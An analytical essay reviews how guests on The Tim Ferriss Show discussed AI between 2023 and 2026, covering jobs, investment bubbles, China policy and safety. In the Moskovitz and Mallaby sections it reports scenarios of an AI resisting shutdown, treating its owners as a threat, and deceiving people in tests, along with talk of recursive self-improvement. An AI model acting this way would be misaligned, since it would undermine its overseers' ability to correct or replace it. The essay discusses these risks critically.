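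He also called Deutsch an accelerationist who wanted no constraints on AI, which is only half right. Deutsch opposed constraints on an AGI, but thought that constraints made an ordinary AI good. Moskovitz feared a machine that pursues its goal and never reconsiders it. By Deutsch's definition, such a machine isn't an AGI, and reasoning with it as one would with a child wouldn't work. Moskovitz never considered whether it would be wrong to keep an AI in a box if it were a person. On the evidence so far, Moskovitz's concern is more pressing, because the systems of 2026 can solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, yet show no sign of the independence that Deutsch requires of a person.

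Ferriss then asked for good news, saying that a close friend had nearly curled up under his desk after hearing the second Eric Schmidt interview. Moskovitz said AI could rearrange everyone's calendar to leave long stretches for concentrated work, and cancel meetings held only to share updates. It could identify a decision that a group had discussed but never made, or remind a team of a risk it had identified months earlier. It might also detect from their messages that marketing and sales were fighting. Asana had already released a writing assistant in beta, along with tools to summarise long threads and break tasks into steps.

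Moskovitz said he woke up every day thinking about both better meetings and a possible catastrophe. It is consistent to expect both, but he didn't mention that companies such as Asana help to fund the race he feared when they pay for access to the best available models. He acknowledged that software that watches everyone's work could feel "creepy", but said little about what would happen to managers whose main job is to look for the problems it would find.

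### Kevin Kelly: interns, not replacements

Kelly returned a month after Deutsch and, in Ferriss's transcript, calls the new AI systems "universal personal interns". He said their work was useful but would be embarrassing to release unchecked. He used them for first drafts, which he had always found hard, and posted an AI-made picture every day. A good picture could take half an hour of rewording prompts and searching, so he felt he could call himself its co-creator.

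Ferriss challenged the claim in Kelly's November 2022 *Wired* article that not a single human artist would lose their job to this technology. Kelly replied that AI replaces tasks rather than jobs. He thought nobody in any field had lost a job to AI so far, and suggested a $200 reward for the name of someone who had. Ferriss said he would take the other side of that bet. He described a logo studio with 30 employees, some of them junior, and expected some to need new jobs.

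Ferriss had the better argument. Kelly's distinction holds for jobs that combine many tasks, but some jobs consist largely of the tasks he was handing over, including that of an intern, his own word for the machines. Kelly was more convincing when he said that much AI art replaces nothing. He estimated that people were generating 30 million images a day and that at least 95% of them had an audience of one. His assistant, for example, used AI to illustrate her dreams.

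As in 2016, he expected many specialised AIs that would fade into the background as electricity had, and he thought fears of mass unemployment were premature. His optimism about creative work had become more specific. In 2016 he had expected people to keep the inefficient work, but by 2023 he was sharing the slow, exploratory part of his own work with a machine and describing the human as a director or conductor. He now spoke of "artificial aliens" rather than "artificial smartness", and thought they would be useful because they think differently from people. He called their mixture of brilliance and stupidity "dumbsmarten".

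Kelly's case against a single AI taking over rested on the engineering rule that no machine can be the best at everything. A general AI would resemble a Swiss Army knife, decent at many jobs but never as good as the specialised tool. The rule gives little protection, because a general AI could be worse than the specialised system for every task and still be better than people at all of them.

He opposed bans because he thought people could only steer a technology by using it. None of the inventors of chatbots had foreseen most of their uses, and he mockingly called the belief that thinking alone can solve such problems "thinkism". Steering by use works for harms that people can notice and repair, but not for the bioweapon that Moskovitz described, because its use would reveal the harm too late.

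Ferriss asked for predictions for the next five to ten years. Kelly later started to look 15 years ahead, but broke off and offered scenarios instead. In one, AI spread everywhere without getting much better, just as virtual reality had become a million times cheaper since the 1980s but not a million times better. In another, AI made a second leap and learned to reason deductively. He said this would be "huge", but he saw no evidence of it. The proofs of 2026 show that AI did make that leap, about three years into those 15. Kelly underestimated the systems, even though he had warned Ferriss that they kept going further than anyone expected.

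### Writers, companions and upheaval

Hugh Howey wrote *Wool*, the self-published novel behind the television series *Silo*. The transcript index lists his AI topic as "How AI Will Upend Your Life", but the transcript page, *Hugh Howey, Author of Silo and Wool* (Ferriss, 2024), uses the milder "Living in The AI Age".

The title of Rick Rubin's episode also mentions both AI and creative work. Mullenweg's title includes "Leveraging Open Source" as well as "Thriving in an AI World". Open source means something different to him than to Moskovitz, who worried about freely available models, because Mullenweg built his career on WordPress, software that anyone may copy and change.

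AI companions appear in the titles of two host-led episodes from 2023 (#670 and #704) but in none of the guest episodes' titles. The title of the Random Show episode at the turn of 2024 included "AI Upheaval" (#712), and the title a year later included AI, aliens and bitcoin among its predictions (#785).

### Danny Hillis: human intelligence on a machine

Hillis studied AI at MIT under Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of the field, and decided that AI would not get far without large parallel computers, which work on many parts of a problem at once. Experts told him these were impractical because of Amdahl's law. Under this law, if a twentieth of a job has to run one step at a time, adding processors can never make the whole job more than 20 times faster. Hillis recalls in *Legendary Inventor Danny Hillis (Plus Kevin Kelly)* that he couldn't find the flaw in this argument at the time. He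 went ahead because the brain manages with components far slower than transistors. He later saw that the law assumes a job of fixed size, whereas people with bigger computers take on bigger jobs.

Hillis's company, Thinking Machines, built the fastest computers in the world for years but never became a good business. Hillis says someone at one of his chip suppliers had the better idea of selling similar chips for video games, and that company became Nvidia. Modern AI runs on enormous numbers of such chips. Progress so far has come from Hillis's approach, but Deutsch could still be right that an AGI would need little computing power, since he was talking about a program nobody has written.

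The episode's title contrasts "Real AI" with "AI" in quotation marks, a distinction Hillis based on where the intelligence comes from. Long before the internet, he had written a story called "The Songs of Eden", in which monkeys repeat one another's grunts. They get better at telling the sounds apart, and the catchiest and most useful sounds spread, until the monkeys become people and their songs become culture. He predicted that engineers might make AI the same way, by building a powerful enough machine and infecting it with human culture. He thought training on human data had done this, and had produced "human intelligence on an artificial substrate" rather than artificial intelligence. He thought the systems of 2024 were at the stage of imitation, where children also start, and were just beginning to get beyond it.

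The top of the episode's page carries the remark that "it may be easier to actually make intelligence than to understand intelligence" (The Tim Ferriss Show, 2024). Deutsch held the opposite view, that nobody could build an AGI without first understanding what it was supposed to do. The systems that produced the 2026 proofs are evidence for the remark, at least for abilities short of Deutsch's AGI, because their makers still can't fully explain how the systems work.

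Hillis's description fits the origin of these systems better than their results. A proof that no human had found is hard to call human intelligence, even if the machine learned mathematics from human writing. His own story also makes his distinction between machine intelligence and ours less clear. If people became intelligent when culture took hold in the brains of monkeys, then the human brain is a substrate too, and a machine's intelligence can't be less real than ours just because it learned from human culture.

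## Episodes of 2025 and 2026

At least 16 episodes from these two years mention AI in the title or description. The table gives a claim from the transcript for #838, #839, #840, #859, #870 and #875, and a topic from the title or description for the other ten.

| Episode | Air date | Guest | Main AI claim or topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| #792 | Early 2025 | Seth Godin | Topic: the use and misuse of AI |
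| #796 | Early 2025 | L.A. Paul | Topic: AI ethics |
| #812 | Mid-2025 | None (host-led) | Topic: AI and your genome |
| #826 | About September 2025 | None (host-led) | Topic: current AI tools |
| #834 | November 2025 | David Baszucki | Topic: AI films in three to five years |
| #838 | About 1 December 2025 | None (Random Show) | Claim: Google is ahead, and large companies will replace staff with AI |
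| #839 | 9 December 2025 | Fei-Fei Li | Claim: AI will reshape whole societies, and people should have a say in it |
| #840 | 17 December 2025 | Bill Gurley | Claim: AI is a real technological wave and a magnet for speculators |
| #859 | March 2026 | None (Q&A) | Claim: relationships and knowledge that isn't online will gain value |
| #863 | 29 April 2026 | Elad Gil | Topic: the "misty AI frontier" |
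| #870 | June 2026 | Sebastian Mallaby | Claim: an AI catastrophe is unlikely but possible, and the US and China should jointly restrict open models |
| #875 | July 2026 | None (Random Show) | Claim: models that improve every day are 12 to 18 months away |
| #877 | July 2026 | None (Q&A) | Topic: enduring skills for the age of AI |
| #886 | October 2026 | None (host-led) | Topic: AI assistants |
| #887 | October 2026 | None (host-led) | Topic: *The 4-Hour Workweek* in a world of AI |
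| #890 | November 2026 | None (Q&A on stage) | Topic: estate agents' questions about AI |

The dates for Li and Gurley are exact and come from the show notes that The Tim Ferriss Show (2025) published with each episode. Most of the other dates are approximate. Baszucki, who runs the game platform Roblox, spent only a few minutes on predictions, according to the timestamps on Castbox's page for the show.

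### Fei-Fei Li: people and spatial intelligence

Li is a Stanford computer scientist who led ImageNet, a collection of 15 million labelled pictures used to train machines to recognise objects. She also runs an AI company, World Labs, so she has a commercial interest in the technology. She called AI a "civilizational technology", meaning one powerful enough to change a society's economy, culture and politics. In Ferriss's transcript, her economic evidence was a claim she had heard but not verified, that AI produced two of the four percentage points of US growth in the previous year. The four-point total is too high, since the US economy grew by about 2.8% in 2024.

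Li complained that Silicon Valley talks about technology and growth, politicians talk about whatever wins votes, and neither talks enough about the people who will live with AI. She worried that some were losing their dignity and sense of having a part in the future. Ferriss asked whether the public was too worried, not worried enough or worried about the wrong things. Li called herself a "pragmatic optimist" and said Americans and Western Europeans worry more than people in Asia and the Middle East. *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a 32-country survey by Ipsos, found a similar split between Asia and the West. Li wished Americans were more hopeful, and said technologists like her had a responsibility to communicate better.

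That answer treats fear mainly as a communication problem. But someone who expects to lose a job to AI may understand AI well, and a real say in AI would have to include the power to refuse some of it.

World Labs works on what Li calls spatial intelligence, the ability to see a three-dimensional scene, understand it and act in it. The company is building a model that generates virtual worlds for designers to use and robots to interact with. Packing a sandwich takes a good deal of spatial intelligence, from recognising the bread to putting the sandwich in a bag. Li said AI was still at a very early stage in this area compared with language. A year later, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026) supported the part of her claim about seeing. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the leading models' wrong answers on questions that people find easy.

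According to the episode's timestamps, "the messy middle of labor" is among the things people underrate, and World Labs cares more about whether applicants embrace AI tools than about their degrees. The timestamps also include an exercise for schools in which a teacher shows students an AI's B-minus answer and challenges them to beat it.

### Bill Gurley: a real boom and a bubble

In *Bill Gurley* (Ferriss, 2025), Ferriss asks Gurley, a venture capitalist at Benchmark who backed Uber, whether AI is a bubble. Gurley says that people can believe in AI and still call it a bubble. Drawing on the scholar Carlota Perez, he argues that a real technological wave brings bubble-like behaviour with it, because speculators rush in after a new technology makes some people rich quickly.

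This explains why people would speculate, but not how overpriced AI companies are or when prices might fall. Gurley pointed to circular deals as signs of excess. Microsoft invested in OpenAI, which agreed to buy services from Microsoft, so some of Microsoft's sales came from its own money. Nvidia gave money to the data-centre company CoreWeave and agreed to buy any services CoreWeave had left over. Gurley said that companies that want clean accounts don't do this. Some of the companies making these deals told him the sums were immaterial, and he wondered why, in that case, they made the deals at all.

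Gurley was most concerned about ordinary investors. Promoters were selling stakes in special purpose vehicles, which are one-off funds that buy stock in a single private company, and some promoters didn't have the stock. He said the investments with hundredfold returns were made long ago, and that the odds of finding a winner now were "really, really low".

He would still choose AI if he were backing startups himself. Professional investors had "zero interest" in anything else, so a startup without AI would struggle to raise its next round. Bubbles also keep going this way, with each investor buying partly because they expect the next one to. He would look for founders who know a particular industry well and are building something far from what OpenAI is likely to build next. Such industries have their own data and long series of tasks, like putting a mortgage together, that a model can't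 handle just by answering questions.

Gurley had spent ten days in six Chinese cities that summer. He said Americans hear "communism" and picture a state that wastes capital and invents nothing. Drawing on Dan Wang's book *Breakneck*, he described provinces that compete to carry out national plans, led by officials who are promoted if they do well. Hundreds of companies compete to make solar panels, electric cars and now robots. The results include unused bridges, but also innovative companies whose prices no American manufacturer can match. If Li is right that AI's next frontier is the physical world, this industrial strength could matter as much as the quality of China's chatbots.

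He advised workers in any field to become "the most AI-enabled version of yourself". This is sensible for one person, but it protects her less if all her colleagues do the same, and very little if her employer then needs half as many workers.

### Sebastian Mallaby: the race as insiders describe it

Mallaby writes about finance at the Council on Foreign Relations, and his book *The Infinity Machine* is about Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. None of the show's known guests heads a leading AI laboratory, so his interview is the closest listeners have come to hearing from someone who does. He pitched the book to Hassabis weeks before ChatGPT came out and later interviewed more than 100 AI insiders. He admires Hassabis, and in Ferriss's transcript, *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis*, he says he chose the subject partly because "I love Demis".

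The "religion of AI" in the episode's title refers to a habit Mallaby noticed among these people. He thinks AGI, which he defines as intelligence that rivals human cognition, is so exciting and frightening that people reach for religious language to talk about it. His examples come from interviews and public events:

- Hassabis told him that reality was "screaming at me" to understand it, and that understanding nature would bring him closer to what he would call God.
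- Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, burned an effigy of a misaligned AI in a fire pit at a company retreat.
- David Gammon, an early DeepMind investor, said that building AGI was "finding God's algorithm".
- The investor Marc Andreessen mocks people who expect AI to transform the world suddenly, and compares them to Christians awaiting the rapture.

Hassabis was explaining why he does the work, Sutskever was dramatising a danger, and Andreessen was insulting his opponents. Mallaby also describes a 2009 talk in which Shane Legg, later of DeepMind, forecast superintelligence by 2030 and giggled when someone asked how to stop it. Mallaby calls the forecast "unbelievably spot on", which is premature because 2030 is still more than three years away.

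Mallaby describes Hassabis as a man with a mission. Hassabis decided at about 17 to build powerful AI, and raised $2 million in exchange for half of DeepMind when few investors took the idea seriously. He was exasperated when some investors later asked what the product was, because he believed AGI would change every product. Google bought the company for $650 million, and Mallaby estimates that it spent close to $10 billion on DeepMind's research over the next decade. Before one of their first meetings, Hassabis asked Mallaby to read *Ender's Game*, a novel about a boy who saves humanity from aliens, and then told him "that's really how I see myself".

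Ferriss also quoted someone else in the book, whom he didn't name, as saying that people could only hope that whoever reached superintelligence first was good and trained it well. If that is right, public safety depends on the character of a few founders, and it is only partly reassuring that one of them identifies with Ender.

The boldest argument Mallaby reports came from the head of a laboratory, also unnamed, who expected chips to get past US export limits and Huawei to make good AI chips eventually. The lab head thought this wouldn't matter, because by 2028 AI would reach recursive self-improvement, in which each model writes the next one. Progress would then go "vertical", and whoever was ahead at that point would have won.

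Mallaby disagrees. He argued that a superintelligent model on a company's server does nothing for a country's economy or army until people install it in working systems, which takes time, chips and energy. But he allowed an exception that weakens his argument considerably. The US government could use the model immediately to break into Chinese networks and plant hidden access, so that it could disable them in a war over Taiwan. He said nobody in the debate admits to this aim, and Ferriss replied that he couldn't see why any superpower wouldn't do it. China would then have the same reason to fear an American lead that Eric Schmidt described in 2021, even if the rest of the economy adopted AI slowly.

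Later evidence neither confirms nor rules out the 2028 date. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. But *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, October 2026) tested whether two models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one, and the better model achieved only 15% of the human method's gain.

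### Mallaby on safety, jobs and China

Mallaby began his research unworried. He reasoned that evolution gave people a drive to survive and pass on their DNA, which machines lack. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, changed Mallaby's mind with a thought experiment. In it, you fear that a Russian or Chinese AI will attack yours and that you are too slow to see it coming, so you tell your AI to watch for attacks and make sure it survives. That instruction gives it a survival instinct. Mallaby adds that models have already deceived people in tests. He concludes that the probability of doom is low but can't be zero, and he calls it "crazy" that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief scientist, puts it at zero.

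Hinton reaches the same conclusion as Dustin Moskovitz did in 2023, but in fewer steps. Moskovitz thought a machine might resist being switched off because that would help it achieve some other goal, whereas in Hinton's story its owners explicitly ask for self-preservation. For the story to end in disaster, the AI must also treat its owners as a threat, for instance when they try to replace it.

Mallaby thinks Anthropic is "in a class of its own" in its approach to this problem. He praises the approach as imaginative but offers no evidence that it works. As he explains the company's view, a model that has read everything people write learns to imitate every kind of character, including ones that enjoy breaking rules, so a list of prohibitions may not restrain it. Anthropic therefore gives the model something like a letter from a dead parent to a child turning 18, with moral dilemmas and the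 reasons for handling them well. David Deutsch had recommended much the same approach, but only for an AGI.

He expects governments to take more control. The Trump administration first left AI companies alone, he said, but took over decisions about who could use Anthropic's Mythos model once it saw how well Mythos could break into computer systems. He doubts that the government will ruin AI companies' profits, because it sees the companies as strategic assets against China.

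Mallaby compares AI's effect on jobs to the "China shock". Chinese imports displaced about two million American workers between 1999 and 2011, a small share of the labour market, yet both parties turned against free trade. AI will displace more people, so he expects a bigger backlash, even if abundance follows in 20 to 40 years. The comparison is weakened by the fact that import losses fell on particular industries and wiped some of them out. Losses spread thinly across every office might produce different politics.

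Mallaby's main proposal is that the United States and China copy the Cold War approach to nuclear proliferation. Deterrence kept the superpowers from fighting each other, while inspections and the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty limited who else could get a bomb. For AI, this would mean restricting powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download, so that criminals and terrorists can't use them. American officials had told him that nobody in China cared about AI safety, but when he went there in March 2026, academics and executives raised it unprompted. Mallaby supported the US chip controls in 2022. He now thinks they have given the United States a lead of only about eight months, and he would loosen them to get a deal.

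Officials told Mallaby that Chinese researchers' views don't bind their government, and that Beijing breaks its commitments. He answered that Nikita Khrushchev was hard to negotiate with too, though Khrushchev had been out of power for almost four years when countries signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Verification is the larger difficulty, because inspectors can count centrifuges and weigh uranium, but a model is a file that anyone can copy. Mallaby argues for trying anyway because he sees the alternative as ever more powerful free models with no agreement.

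### Kevin Rose's predictions

The forecasts below come from the transcripts of two episodes of *The Random Show*, #838 and #875. Rose used to work at Google and owns shares in its sister company Waymo.

| Prediction | Episode | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Apple will probably license Google's Gemini | #838 | Apparently right: by July, Rose said Google was powering much of Apple's technology |
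| Google is "in the driver's seat" | #838 | Partly right: Google shares the lead with OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Bloated companies will automate jobs and raise profits in two to three years | #838 | Due by the end of 2028 |
| The US will need three to five times its power capacity within a decade | #838 | Due in 2035, and probably far too high |
| Google, Anthropic and OpenAI are the big three, and Meta won't make it | #875 | Right about the three so far |
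| Models will improve continuously in 12 to 18 months | #875 | Due between July 2027 and January 2028 |

The power forecast is the easiest to check. In November 2026 the International Energy Agency projected that the world's data centres would double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 (*IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, Asianet Newsable). Even if the whole increase were in the United States, it would equal only about 12% of the country's current generation.

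Rose expects "self-improving" models, by which he means models that keep learning after release, as a child does from day to day. Companies now train a model, release it and start on the next. Rose's use of the term is milder than that of the laboratory head who talked to Mallaby, because a model could keep learning without being able to design its successor.

Rose judged Google's technology better than its share price. In #838 he said he wouldn't put "a single dollar" into the largest AI companies at their valuations at the time. Ferriss bought a lot of stock in Alphabet, Google's parent, largely because of Rose's enthusiasm, and said in July that it had since risen 40%.

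Rose also expects free Chinese models to spread, because people can run them at home on a $4,000 machine and avoid monthly bills. He thinks the models it can run would be about eight months behind the best, which many users wouldn't mind. Mallaby wants Washington and Beijing to restrict models of this kind, so his treaty would have to overcome their popularity as well as the two governments' distrust.

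### Ferriss's advice and his falling royalties

Ferriss warned of an "AI tsunami" in the title of his March 2026 Q&A. According to the show's timestamps, AI took up 28 of the first 30 minutes. He called himself a non-technical "muggle" in the transcript, *Q&A with Tim*, and referred listeners who wanted forecasts to *Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner.

Ferriss's own advice was to build an offline advantage. Millions of people may already have asked a chatbot whether a given stock is a good investment, and they all get roughly the same answer. Ferriss can text a friend whose rare expertise isn't online. He told writers to go out and do interesting things, because machines had become too good at analysis to compete with. The advice works best for people who already have contacts like his. For everyone else, he recommended small events, meeting people in person,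 and two startups, Apt for career guidance and Oboe for learning. He disclosed that he had invested in both.

Ferriss also advised against using AI for "any skill you want to preserve in your head". He lets it criticise his drafts, but it always offers to make the changes too, and he tries to refuse. Mallaby similarly uses AI to summarise a scientist's papers before an interview but never to write, because writing is how he finds out what he thinks. By July, Ferriss was finding his rule harder to follow. He told Rose that a model trained on his work could do in 30 seconds what took him 30 hours, and that this drained his motivation to write.

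Ferriss decided against adding a section on AI assistants to *The 4-Hour Workweek* because it would be out of date as soon as it was printed. In October he covered the subject in two podcast episodes instead (#886 and #887).

AI may already be taking readers away from Ferriss. He told Mallaby that his book royalties had been steady until 2022, then fell by 5% in 2023, 13% in 2024 and 46% in 2025, and were on course to fall by at least 57% in 2026. His 2026 royalties would be about a fifth of their 2022 level if each figure is a change from the year before, or a little under half if they all compare with 2022. Ferriss blames ChatGPT, and the timing fits, but one author's sales can't rule out other causes, such as the age of his best-known books. If he is right, his advice that writers go out and do something interesting is incomplete, because a chatbot can summarise their work once it is published.
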